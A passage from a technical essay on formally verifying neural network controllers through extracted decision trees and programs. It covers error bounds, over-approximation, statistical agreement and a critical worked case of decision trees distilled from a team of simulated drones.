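The same difference matters for anyone who deploys the tree. Something still has to turn the image into those variables, and if that is a neural network, no proof about the tree covers its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most verification needs a model of the environment in terms of such variables anyway. That is true, but the perception step remains unverified. A robustness proof helps a little, since a reading that is off by less than ε does not change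 the action. But here the proofs cover only the neighborhoods of five states, and they do not show that the action is a good one.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A proof covers every state in the verified domain, including those that rarely or never came up in training. In the toy game, the repaired tree will return a fast ball that starts in the extreme corner, even if no training run included one.

The proof guarantees nothing about inputs outside its domain, even ones that look ordinary. A ball with a vertical speed of 2.1 looks much like one with a speed of 2, but the researchers did not include it in the domain. The tree might return that ball every time or never. Engineers can at least write down the domain's boundary, so that a runtime guard or an operator can take over when the system crosses it.

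*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) shows how abruptly a guarantee can stop applying when the task changes. It compares five policies for an agent that has to complete five jobs. All five policies led to the same reachable states with the same probabilities, so anything provable about the behaviour of one was true of all. With six to ten jobs, the policies behaved differently and had different chances of finishing. The analysis for five jobs could not have shown which would do better.

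Outside the verified domain, only experience can show how well a program works. Many researchers have reported that short programs work better in new conditions than networks do. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined the experiments behind such reports and found that much of the programs' advantage came from how the earlier researchers had set up the networks.

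One of these experiments used a car-racing simulator. Programs that imitated a network had completed laps on unfamiliar tracks where the networks crashed. But the networks drove faster, lapping one training track in 54 seconds while the program took 61. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that speed was the problem and halved its weight in the reward. The new networks took 77 seconds. Of those that learned to complete this training track, 76% finished one unfamiliar track and 69% finished another. On a harder training track, every network that learned to complete a lap also finished two unfamiliar tracks. But the new reward made the training tracks harder to learn, and only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the first and 4 of 15 the second.

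In a set of grid puzzles, the programs received only the squares around the agent, while some of the networks they were compared with received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited input as the programs, plus its last action. They trained it on grids no larger than 12 × 12 and tested it on 100 × 100 grids. The network got perfect scores on four of five tasks, while the programs did so on two.

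Their other two experiments are slightly more favourable to programs. In a parking task with tighter gaps than in training, programs succeeded from 16% of starting positions and networks from 18%, but two of the 30 programs succeeded from all 100 test positions, which none of the networks did. In a large maze with few walls, a Python program written by an automated search found the way every time, while networks almost always failed. The program used a textbook search algorithm that keeps a queue of squares to visit, which networks have trouble learning to do. But this result comes from a single run of the automated search, and the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares.

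A program may therefore do well in new conditions because it uses few inputs or acts cautiously, and a network can sometimes have the same advantages. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) gives similar evidence from a comparison of controllers that allocate computing resources as demand changes. One agent, trained on randomly varying demand, met its service targets when demand was constant, periodic or steadily rising, but not when it came in bursts or sudden spikes. A carefully calibrated rule that depends only on current processor use did better than many of the trained agents when conditions changed. People wrote that rule by hand, so its success is evidence for simple rules, not for extraction. A program extracted from one of those agents might well have had the same trouble with spikes.

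### Replacements in practice

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, extracted trees from two networks that manage internet traffic and ran the trees in place of the networks on test systems. One network, Pensieve, chooses the quality of each segment of a streamed video, and the other, AuTO, schedules data flows inside a data centre. Their extraction method, Metis, weights training examples as VIPER does.

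The trees performed almost as well as the networks. Pensieve's score for the viewer's experience fell by less than 0.6%, and AuTO's performance by no more than 2%. The networks had improved on earlier hand-written rules by 14% and by up to 48%, so the trees kept most of the benefit. They were also far cheaper to run, as the figures from Meng and colleagues show:

| Cost | Network | Extracted tree |
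|---|---|---|
| Extra time to load a video page (Pensieve) | 9.36 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| Time to schedule one data flow (AuTO) | 62 milliseconds | about 2.3 milliseconds |
| The same decision on a programmable network card | hardly feasible | 0.009 milliseconds |

The extra speed also improved scheduling. Many flows in a data centre finish in less than 62 milliseconds, before the neural network can decide how to schedule them. On one set of traffic, the tree could schedule 33% more flows, carrying 46% more data. Although the additional flows were shorter than any the tree had learned from, average performance improved by 1.5% on one set of traffic and 4.4% on another.

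The tree for Pensieve copied a fault from the network. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice is always the 2,850 setting, but the network selected it only 0.4% of the time and otherwise alternated between 1,850 and 4,300. The tree did the same. Because the tree had an explicit training set, the researchers could add more examples of the neglected settings and refit it, which takes less than a minute. The corrected tree scored about 1% higher than the network on average.

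Meng and colleagues did not prove any properties of their trees, and they write that how well the trees generalise still needs investigation. Their results show that the replacements need few resources and perform well, but don't show that they are safe. VIPER's large tree for the simulated running robot has no proof either. It earned about 4% less reward than the network and has little advantage over it except that someone could try to verify it.

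One formula for cloud cover runs as part of a much larger climate model, though it replaced an older formula rather than a network. Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells, often about 80 kilometres across, and have to estimate how much of each cell is cloudy. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) fitted both networks and formulas to detailed simulations of storms. On this data, the best network had a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points of cloud cover. A formula with 11 adjustable constants had nearly twice that error, about 10.2 points.

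None of these candidates worked well when the researchers first applied them to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations, in which the amounts of cloud water and ice were different. After they readjusted each one using a single column of the atmosphere at a single moment, one of the formulas had the smallest error, but the networks did better with a year of data. The formula had no advantage before adjustment, but it needed very little new data to adapt.

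Two years later, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, put the formula into the global atmospheric model ICON-A. At first the model's balance of incoming and outgoing radiation was badly off, because other parts of the model had been adjusted to suit the old formula. The researchers retuned 24 constants, ten of them in the new formula, using several hundred short simulations. Over a simulated 20 years, the error in global cloud cover was 15.4% lower than in the original model after the same kind of tuning, and the formula required no extra computing. The largest improvement, about 76%, was over the Southern Ocean. The new formula increased cloud cover over Canada and Greenland, where the original model already had too much.

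## Keeping the network: when a proof about the program applies to it

When the program only explains the network, the network keeps running, so a proof about the program does not cover the running system without a transfer argument. From strongest to weakest, the four available arguments rest on identical outputs, on outputs that never differ by more than a known amount, on a set of possible outputs that always includes the network's, and on agreement in random tests. Below, P(x) is the program's output on input x, N(x) is the network's, and D is the verified domain.

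### Exact equivalence

Suppose that P(x) = N(x) for every x in D. Any property that concerns only inputs in D and the resulting outputs then holds for both the program and the network or for neither. This includes properties of a control loop, because if the two systems start in the same state and meet the same disturbances, they choose the same first action, reach the same second state, and so on. This reasoning applies only while the inputs stay in D, so the proof about the program must also show that they do.

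When there are few possible inputs, engineers can compare the program and the network on every one, as with the 32 cases of Craven's five-input network. With continuous inputs, they can convert the network into an equivalent program instead of training a program to imitate it. This works for networks of ReLUs, the hidden units described earlier, which output either zero (off) or their sum (on). As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs. A tree can therefore reproduce the network exactly if its tests determine which units are on and each leaf holds the matching linear function. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network, meaning one without loops, has such a tree.

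Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, convert a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, and one hidden unit, which outputs h = max(x₁, 0). The network gives its three actions the scores 0.001, 0 and h, and takes the action with the highest score. The conversion goes as follows:

1. The hidden unit can be off or on, so the first test is whether x₁ ≤ 0.
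2. If x₁ ≤ 0, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0. Action 1 always wins, so this branch ends in a leaf.
3. If x₁ > 0, the scores are 0.001, 0 and x₁. Either action 1 or action 3 can win, so the tree needs another test, whether x₁ ≤ 0.001.
4. If it is, the leaf is action 1, and if not, action 3.

In a larger network, the algorithm goes through the hidden units in order. It checks whether each unit could still be either on or off, given the results of the earlier tests, and adds a test only if both are possible. Each check is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

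These checks matter because a tree that tested every unit on every path would double in size with each unit. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), an earlier paper on exact conversion, acknowledges this exponential growth. Many combinations of on and off units can't occur. In *Towards Formal Explainability*, Schlüter (2025) gives the example of nested ReLUs, max(3·max(x, 0) + 2, 0). The inner unit can be on or off, but the outer unit receives at least 2 and is always on, so only two of the four combinations are possible. He converted 3,000 small networks, with two to four layers of 5 to 20 units, and found impossible combinations in every architecture, with more of them in deeper layers.

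In the first layer, though, impossible combinations appeared only when there were more units than inputs. A first layer with 20 units and 30 input features can therefore produce 2²⁰ branches, about a million, before the second layer adds any. Chang and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the size of the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the layers. The main factor in their bound is found by raising each hidden layer's width to the power of the number of inputs and multiplying the results. For two hidden layers of 32 units, this factor is about a million with two inputs and about a trillion with four. Exact conversion therefore suits controllers that read a few measurements but is infeasible for networks that read camera images.

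An exact tree also makes verification only somewhat easier. Chang and colleagues kept the network as the controller and used the tree only for the proof. In one task, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, they used a network with a single hidden unit. Their solver needed more than 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) to follow the network for more than 38 steps. With the equivalent tree, it took that long only beyond 64 steps. For the cart-pole problem, they couldn't verify either the network or the tree beyond ten steps this way. When they instead enclosed the reachable states in a box after every step or two, they got to 200 steps for the car and 25 for the cart-pole. The tree made these proofs up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the cart-pole.

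Some conversions that their developers describe as exact leave out part of the domain. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) save memory by building only the branches that the training data reach. Each branch is correct for its whole region, including points that were not in the data, but the tree has no branch for a combination of units that never came up in training. Their software can add branches later. Until it has added all the branches that D requires, a proof about the tree does not cover the unfamiliar inputs that need the missing ones. Monke and colleagues also point out that units with curved outputs can only be converted approximately, and that their trees are hard to read because each test combines several features.

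The theorems also assume exact arithmetic. A computer rounds numbers, so the running network may choose differently from the tree when an input is near the boundary between two actions. Strictly speaking, a proof about the running network has to allow for this rounding.

### A uniform error bound

Now suppose the outputs may differ by at most ε, so that |P(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D. If the program's output never exceeds 0.8, the network's never exceeds 0.8 + ε. If the limit is 1.0, ε = 0.1 is small enough, because the network stays at or below 0.9. With ε = 0.3, the network could reach 1.1. It may still respect the limit, but the bound doesn't prove that it does. For a proof about the program to apply to the network, the program has to satisfy the property with at least ε to spare.

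The same reasoning covers some other properties:

- If a system picks the action with the highest score, and the bound applies to the scores, the network picks the same action as the program wherever the program's best score leads the next by more than 2ε. The best score can drop by ε while another rises by ε.
- If the program's output varies by at most r within some neighbourhood, the network's varies by at most r + 2ε.

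A small ε is hard to achieve with a tree that has a fixed output at each leaf. If the tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary where the network's output is continuous, the network's value there differs from at least one of those values by at least 0.5, so ε is at least 0.5. To get a small ε, the tree needs many leaves with small jumps between them, or a formula at each leaf.

Engineers have to prove the bound for every input, and the largest difference found in a set of tests does not prove it. One method is to search for the worst case. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) uses an optimiser to find the largest difference between the equations of a power grid and a network that stands in for them. Its formulation of the full problem is "intractably complex", so the search needs simplifications. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control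 Systems* (2023) joins a large network and a smaller version of it into one augmented network, then uses this to compute the largest difference between the two over a set of inputs.

Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues convert two networks exactly and subtract one result from the other in *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (2023). The difference shows whether the networks ever disagree by more than ε, and on which inputs. The same method could compare a network with an extracted tree that has linear tests and formulas. However, the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the networks, as in exact conversion.

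### Sampling with limits on the slope

Sampling can also give a uniform bound if we know how fast the outputs can change between samples. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d.

Two papers by researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and colleagues elsewhere apply this to model predictive control. A model predictive controller plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, carries out the first action, and then plans again. This takes time, so engineers train a network to imitate the controller and run the network instead. The proof is about the controller, which corresponds to the extracted program in our case. The argument applies even though the network learned from the controller, because it depends only on how far apart their outputs are.

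The proof in Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, is short. Let K be the controller, and sample enough states that every state x in D lies within a distance δ of some sampled state xᵢ. Then:

1. K's output changes by at most L_K × δ between x and xᵢ.
2. At xᵢ itself, K and the network differ by at most ε₀, which engineers can check for every sample.
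3. The network's output changes by at most L_N × δ between xᵢ and x.

The difference at x is therefore at most (L_K + L_N) × δ + ε₀. To guarantee a chosen bound ε, the samples must be dense enough that δ = (ε − ε₀) / (L_K + L_N).

The method's main drawback is the number of samples it needs. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) applies it to a simulated chemical reactor whose state is four concentrations. With L_K = 3.15, L_N = 3.5, ε₀ = 0.01 and a target of ε = 0.05, the formula gives δ = 0.006, and covering the domain took 6,417,883 samples. Halving δ would take about 16 times as many, and each additional state variable would multiply the number again.

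"Certified" slightly overstates the result, because the researchers got L_K by measuring slopes at 10,000 points and may have missed a steeper place. The controller's output can also jump from one state to another, so the proof needs a sample in the same smooth region as x. The researchers acknowledge that dense sampling alone doesn't ensure this. Both problems are easier to handle with an extracted tree, because the slope is zero within a leaf with a fixed output and engineers know exactly where each leaf ends. If they sample the network densely inside every leaf, the bound becomes L_N × δ + ε₀.

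### How errors build up in a control loop

A limit on the error in each action is not yet a limit on where the system ends up, because every action affects the states that follow. Suppose that a controller has planned a series of actions and that each action actually taken differs from the plan by at most ε. Let L_u be the most that the next state can change per unit of change in the action, and let L be the most by which a difference between two states can be multiplied in one step. After one step, the system is at most L_u × ε away from the planned state. The next step multiplies this distance by up to L and adds another L_u × ε. After n steps, the distance is at most

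(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) × L_u × ε = (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) × L_u × ε.

The closed form on the right applies when L is not 1. If L is 1, the limit grows by the same amount at every step. If L is below 1, the system damps errors and the limit never exceeds L_u × ε / (1 − L). If L is above 1, the limit grows exponentially.

Alsmeier and colleagues work this out for a simulated drone that moves up and down. The network's thrust may differ from the controller's by up to 3 newtons, within a range of 60, and L is 1.05. With a small allowance for other disturbances, each step adds 0.151 to the limit on the distance, which reaches 9.41 after 29 steps. The drone's altitude may vary over 60 metres and its velocity over 50 metres per second. Staying 9.41 away from both ends of each range reduces them by about 31% and 37%. If L were 1, the limit after 29 steps would be about 4.4, and if L were 0.9, it would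 never exceed 1.51.

A robust controller allows for such errors by keeping each planned state inside the true limits, with a margin at least as large as the error that could have built up by that step. Its designers can then prove that the real system respects the limits and settles near its target, as long as no disturbance exceeds the size they allowed for. The proof also covers the network, because the network's departures from the controller are disturbances of this kind. The 2026 version of the theorem holds with probability 1, because it relies on random noise to keep the system away from the exceptional states where the controller's output is not smooth.

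In the reactor example, the researchers ran the network from 100 starting states for 160 steps each. It violated no limits and averaged 0.59 milliseconds per decision, compared with 20.7 for the controller. Its largest error was 0.00086, less than a fiftieth of the 0.05 that the controller allowed for. The controller gave up operating room to allow for errors far larger than any in these runs because the proof has to cover the worst state.

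To use this argument for an extracted program, engineers have to prove that the system stays safe even if every action differs from the program's choice by up to ε. The proofs for Bastani and colleagues' trees include no such margin. The argument suits continuous actions, such as thrust or braking force, but not the moves in toy Pong, where going left instead of right is a large error. In the wet-road example, the tree brakes at 1 and the network at 0.3, so ε would have to be at least 0.7, and few braking systems would stay safe with errors that large.

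### Over-approximation

An abstraction can also return a set of possible outputs for each input, such as "a brake command between 0.7 and 1". If the set always contains the network's output, the abstraction is an over-approximation. The network's output is then safe whenever the set contains no unsafe output.

*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) builds abstractions of this kind by merging hidden units that behave alike. In some networks, many units have outputs close to 0 or 1 for a given input. Suppose that, for all inputs under study, two units both stay between 0.98 and 1, and that the next unit multiplies one by 2 and the other by −1. The reduced network can replace both units with a range for their combined contribution, from 2 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.96 to 2 × 1 − 0.98 = 1.02. The true contribution is always in this range, though the extremes may never occur.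 If none of the reduced network's possible outputs is unsafe, the original network is safe on the same inputs.

With a uniform error bound ε, the set of values within ε of P(x) is an over-approximation. An over-approximation can also use sets of different widths, wide where the property is easy to satisfy and narrow where it is harder, so it can prove a property for which a single ε would be too large.

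For a control loop, the proof has to follow every action in the set at each step, from every state that earlier actions could have led to. If all of these states are safe for H steps, so is the network's run. But the region they cover can grow so much that the proof fails even for a safe network. The boxes that Chang and colleagues drew around the reachable states have the same drawback, because each box includes some states that the car can't reach.

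An over-approximation can show that the network never does something, but not that it ever does. If the set for some icy road includes full braking, for example, the network may still brake at half force there. An ordinary extracted tree, with one output for each input, is not an over-approximation unless someone adds the sets and proves that they always contain the network's output. To prove this, engineers have to analyse the network's weights, which they hoped to avoid by extracting a program.

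### Statistical agreement

Most extracted programs are supported only by test results. Suppose the program and network agree on all of 3,000 random inputs. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the probability of seeing no disagreements is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. So we can be 95% confident that the two disagree on at most about 0.1% of inputs. In general, n tests without a disagreement give a limit of about 3/n. A single disagreement in 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

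The inputs must be independent draws from a stated distribution, and engineers must not have used them to build or choose the program. The limit holds only for that distribution, so it no longer applies if the distribution of inputs changes after deployment.

The network can violate a property only on inputs where the program violates it or the two disagree. If the program provably satisfies the property everywhere and the two disagree on at most 0.1% of inputs, the network violates the property on at most 0.1% of inputs. No number of tests can lower this limit to zero, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million tests with no disagreements.

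For a controller, even rare disagreements add up. Let H be the number of steps in a run, and from here on let ε be the rate of disagreement per step instead of the size of an error. The bound on the network's failures follows in four steps:

1. Let the program control the system, and at each step record what the network would have done. On average, a run contains H × ε disagreements.
2. The probability that a run contains at least one disagreement can't be higher than this average.
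3. If a run contains none, the network would have produced the same run, given the same start and the same disturbances.
4. The network can therefore fail only in runs where the program fails or where the two disagree at least once:

Pr[network fails] ≤ Pr[program fails] + H × ε.

After their first disagreement, the program and the network may follow different paths, and the bound counts every run with a disagreement as a failure. This is often too pessimistic, but no tighter bound is possible without further information. In the earlier corridor example, "always left" differed from the network on one move in 100, so H × ε = 100 × 1/100 = 1, and the two got opposite results.

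The bound quickly becomes useless as runs get longer. At ε = 0.1%, it adds 1% over ten steps, 25% over 250 steps and 100% over 1,000. Vasic and colleagues' best cart-pole programs chose the same action as the network more than 99% of the time. But with a disagreement rate of 1% over a test run of 200 steps, H × ε is 2, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

Engineers can get a tighter limit by counting runs instead of steps. If 3,000 independent runs contain no disagreement, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of all runs contain one, however long the runs are. The network's probability of failure is then at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the program's. Getting the same limit from the per-step rate would take about 750,000 independent test states for 250-step runs, and states from the same run are not independent.

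The engineers could also let the network control 3,000 runs and count the failures. Zero failures would support the same 0.1% limit without any program. The practical advantage of comparing the network with the program is that the verified program can stay in control during the tests. The engineers only record the network's choices, so a dangerous network does no damage.

With continuous actions, two systems almost never give exactly the same output, so testers must count a disagreement only when the outputs differ by more than some tolerance. They can then combine the test with a controller that is robust to errors of that size. Alsmeier and colleagues describe early work of this kind, in which engineers used a statistical inequality to check whether a network stayed within the permitted error. If it failed, they generated more samples and retrained it.

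### Replaying a fault on the network

A counterexample that a solver finds in the program may not apply to the network, because extraction may have introduced the fault, as it did in the toy Pong tree. To find out, the engineers replay the counterexample on the network. For an input-output property, they give the network the same input and check its output. For a controller, they start the network in the same state, with the same disturbances, and let it choose its own actions, even if it soon leaves the program's path.

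If the network also violates the property, the fault is real, even if the program agrees with the network only 60% of the time. A property that should hold for every input is false as soon as one input violates it, however that input was found. If engineers replay the violation in a simulator, they confirm the fault only for the simulated system.

A replay that shows no violation rules out the fault only on that input. The network may still have the same fault on similar inputs, so it makes sense to try those as well.

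A transfer argument can sometimes show that a counterexample in the program is also one in the network, without replaying it on the network. If the two systems are equivalent, every counterexample transfers. With a uniform error bound of 0.1 and a limit of 1.0, a program output of 1.2 means that the network's output is at least 1.1, which is still over the limit. However, an unsafe value in an over-approximation may be one that the network never produces.

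Replay can also improve the extraction. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) describes a method that compares a proposed automaton with a simplified map of the network's internal states. When the two classify a string differently, the method runs the string on the network. If the network's result differs from the automaton's, the automaton needs correcting. Otherwise, the map was too coarse, and the method refines it. The method therefore reports only real disagreements between the automaton and the network.

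Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the property being checked to guide the extraction of an automaton, then search the automaton for violations. This finds short counterexamples quickly. It can also turn one counterexample into a family of them. An automaton with few states must revisit a state while reading a long string, and the part of the string read between the two visits can be repeated any number of times. If the network also violates the property on the longer strings, the pattern may point to the underlying error.

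Replay can't uncover a fault that the program lacks. On the wet road, the tree brakes fully and the network does not. A solver that analyses the tree finds no counterexample to replay. A verified program is therefore no evidence that the network is free of faults, unless one of the four transfer arguments connects the two.

### Which properties carry over

The table shows what engineers can conclude about the network once they have proved each kind of property for the program.

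| Property | Exact equivalence | Uniform error bound | Over-approximation | Statistical agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output, such as "the output never exceeds 1" | Holds throughout the verified domain | Holds if the program satisfies it with the error bound to spare | Holds if every output in the set satisfies it | Holds for most inputs from the tested distribution, with no guarantee for any particular one |
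| Robustness to small changes in the input | Holds if the whole neighbourhood is in the verified domain | Holds in a weaker form, since the output may vary by up to twice the error bound more | Holds if all possible outputs in the neighbourhood are close enough, or are the same action | Does not carry over, because a disagreement may lie inside the neighbourhood |
| Closed-loop safety | Holds if the proof also shows that the system stays in the verified domain | Holds if the proof allows every action to be off by up to the error bound | Holds if the proof follows every possible action at every step | Does not carry over as a guarantee, only as a limit on the probability of failure |
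| Probability of failure | Same as the program's | At most the program's when its actions are off by up to the error bound in the worst way | At most the highest probability that any choice of actions from the sets can produce | At most the program's plus H × the rate of disagreement per step, at the stated confidence |

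## A worked case: verified decision trees for a team of drones

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained neural networks to fly a team of simulated drones, extracted a decision tree for each drone, and built a verifiable model from the trees. They proved properties of the trees, then tested the networks on some of the same properties. The networks stay in control of the drones, so the trees serve to explain them.

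### The task and the trees

Five drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and try to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves up, down, left or right. It detects targets only within two cells, but it can send one of 128 coded messages to drones up to eight cells away. A run ends when the team has captured all three targets, or after 200 steps. In training, the reward was 10 points per target and another 100 for capturing all of them, minus 1 point per collision and 0.01 per step.

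Farooq and Iqbal fitted the trees to 100,000 recorded decisions from 1,000 runs. Unlike VIPER, their method counts every disagreement between a tree and its network equally, however much it harms performance. Trees that used only the drone's raw observations, a list of 14 numbers, matched the networks 78.2% of the time. The researchers then designed 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received from neighbours. With these features, the trees matched the networks on 97.9% of 20,000 decisions held out of the training data. Each tree has about 1,800 tests.

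### The 18 properties

The researchers translated the trees into the input language of PRISM, a tool that calculates how likely a system is to behave in a given way. PRISM's *Introduction* describes the method as exhaustive search and numerical solution on a precise mathematical model. The model here is a Markov chain, a set of states with the probability of moving from each state to each other one. A state records the drones' positions and messages, the captured targets and the time, all in whole numbers. A test such as "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid.

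Farooq and Iqbal wrote 18 properties, each with a threshold. Five are about safety, six about progress towards the targets, and seven about cooperation. One safety property is that the probability of two drones ever occupying the same cell is at most 1%. The calculation took 52 minutes for five drones, and the model met the thresholds for 16 properties, including all five on safety. The drones captured all targets in 43.8% of runs, short of the required 50%, and divided into distinct roles in 68.8%, short of the required 75%.

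The count of 16 may be one too high. One property requires the team to capture at least three targets in 70% of runs, and another requires it to capture all targets within 200 steps in 50% of runs. Both describe the same event, because there are three targets and every run lasts at most 200 steps. A result of 43.8% fails both, but the paper lists only one failure. It also reports a task success rate of 73.8% for the networks without explaining how this relates to its much lower figures for capturing all targets.

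The origin of the 1% collision threshold is also doubtful. Farooq and Iqbal attribute it to an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator. The current edition, *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), gives pilots non-binding advice about watching for other aircraft and contains no such threshold.

### Between the proof and the networks

PRISM's collision probability of 0.3% applies to the model, and three approximations separate the model from the networks.

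The extraction itself is one of them, since each tree chooses a different action from its network about 2.1% of the time.

The model also adds random actions at the leaves of the trees to represent disagreements between tree and network. A drone that reaches a leaf takes the leaf's action with probability equal to the leaf's purity, and otherwise picks one of the other four actions at random. Purity is the share of held-out examples at that leaf where the network chose the leaf's action, and it averages 0.94. Real disagreements are not random, however. If a network departs from its tree mainly when another drone is about to cross its path, random actions could make the drones look safer than they are. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that this part of the model is conservative. They removed the random actions as a check, and no property's result changed by as much as half a percentage point.

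The third approximation concerns the neighbours. A model of all five drones would be too large, so for collisions the researchers used PRISM to analyse the ten possible pairs separately. The probability that at least one pair collides can't exceed the sum of the ten probabilities, so this step is sound if those probabilities are right. But the drones in a pair also react to the other three. The researchers replaced those three with random processes that move in each direction as often as drones did in 1,000 further simulated runs. These frequencies depend only on a drone's region of the grid, its number of neighbours and a rough distance. The paper reports 48 combinations of these, though the categories it lists multiply to 192. For a team of three, which was small enough to model as a whole, the pairwise method gave a collision probability of 0.12% and the full model gave 0.10%.

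The paper's estimate of the error from this step does not support its conclusion. When the researchers halved the number of calibration runs, the collision probability moved by 0.08 percentage points. They treat this as the largest possible error for one pair and multiply it by the 21 pairs in a team of seven, which gives 1.68 points. They say this leaves the total well below 1%, but the error alone is larger than that. Even for five drones, the ten pairs would add 0.8 points to 0.3%, bringing the total to 1.1%. The true error may be far smaller, but a single sensitivity test can't establish a maximum.

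### Simulating the networks

Farooq and Iqbal therefore checked the networks directly, by running them for 10,000 simulated episodes. They did this for six of the 18 properties:

| Property | PRISM model of the trees | Networks in simulation | 95% margin for the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | ±0.09 |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | ±0.26 |
| Drones always keep the minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% | ±0.29 |
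| The team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | ±0.25 |
| The team captures all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | ±0.98 |
| Drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | ±0.68 |

The networks did slightly better than the model on all six. Farooq and Iqbal write that the safety results agree within the 95% confidence intervals, but every figure for the model lies just outside the network's interval. For collisions, the interval ends at 0.29% and the model's figure is 0.3%. The differences in safety are still small, and the model's estimates are cautious, although the method does not guarantee this. The researchers did not simulate the other two safety properties, which concern deadlock and staying in communication range, so they have only the model's results for those.

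A collision rate of 0.2% means about 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes. If real runs resemble the simulated ones, we can be 95% confident that the networks' true rate is at most about 0.3%, well below the 1% threshold. This calculation doesn't use the trees, so the evidence about the networks' collisions would be just as strong if Farooq and Iqbal had never extracted them.

### The bound on transfer

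The paper also states the bound derived earlier for sequential decisions, which adds the number of steps times the rate of disagreement to the program's probability of failure. With the study's figures, it gives

Pr[networks collide] ≤ 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.203.

This bound does not limit a probability, and Farooq and Iqbal themselves call it vacuous. They give this as the reason for the simulations.

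We can also work backwards to find what fidelity the bound would need. To keep collisions under 1%, the disagreements may add at most 0.01 − 0.003 = 0.007. Over 200 steps, this allows a rate of

0.007 / 200 = 0.000035,

or about one decision in 28,600. The trees disagree with the networks on about one decision in 48.

Even this calculation is too generous for a team, because the researchers define fidelity for each drone's tree separately, and a different move by any one drone can change what happens to all of them. Five drones make 1,000 decisions in a full run, so the bound rises from 4.2 to 1,000 × 0.021 = 21. Staying under 1% would then require each tree to disagree with its network on no more than one decision in about 143,000. Demonstrating such a low rate at 95% confidence would take about 430,000 independent test decisions with no disagreements, but the researchers tested 20,000.

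The argument would still fail if we counted whole runs instead of decisions. A full run has 21 disagreements on average, so few runs are likely to have none.

A better tree would close only part of the gap. The bound uses the probability that the trees themselves fail, but the 0.3% comes from a model with random actions and estimated neighbours. Even if the trees matched the networks perfectly, the researchers would still have to show that the model describes the trees.

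### Where the trees and the networks disagree

Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas, where a drone has at least three others within communication range. Only 7% occurred when another drone was within two cells. They think this explains why the safety results carried over better than the results for capturing targets.

The explanation is plausible, but the percentages need a baseline. If drones spend 7% of their time within two cells of each other, the trees are as unreliable there as anywhere else. Even 7% of the disagreements comes to about 1.5 per full run for the team, each at a moment when a wrong move could cause a collision. A disagreement far from other drones can also matter, because it may put a drone on a path to a later collision.

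The clusters do show where to examine the networks more closely. An engineer could start extra simulations from crowded positions, or from positions near other drones where tree and network choose different moves. The trees also give a readable, if long, account of what the networks respond to. The distance to the nearest target accounts for 18% of the tests, the number of drones in range for 12%, and the distance to the boundary for 9%. A person is unlikely to read all 1,800 tests, so Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the parts, of 8 to 15 nodes, that lead to leaves where collisions are likely.

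The researchers used the trees in this way to study the drones' failure to divide into roles. The relevant decisions depend mostly on the nearest target and the number of drones in range, with no test for which drone has been assigned to which target. The researchers conclude that the drones specialise opportunistically instead of following a plan. This is a useful hypothesis about the networks, but a tree can test only the features its designers supply, so the lack of a test for assignments is weak evidence that the networks have nothing similar.

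A failed property can also be the tree's fault. Farooq and Iqbal repeated the procedure with two kinds of network that exchange continuous messages, which they had to sort into 128 groups for PRISM:

| Networks | Task success | Fidelity of the trees | Properties satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete messages | 73.8% | 97.9% | 16 of 18 |
| TarMAC (continuous) | 71.8% | 86.3% | 14 of 18 |
| CommNet (continuous) | 70.2% | 84.7% | 13 of 18 |

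The three kinds of network are about equally good at the task, so some of the extra failures may come from less faithful trees. Simulating the networks on the failed properties would show whether they do.

### Other starting positions and more cautious bounds

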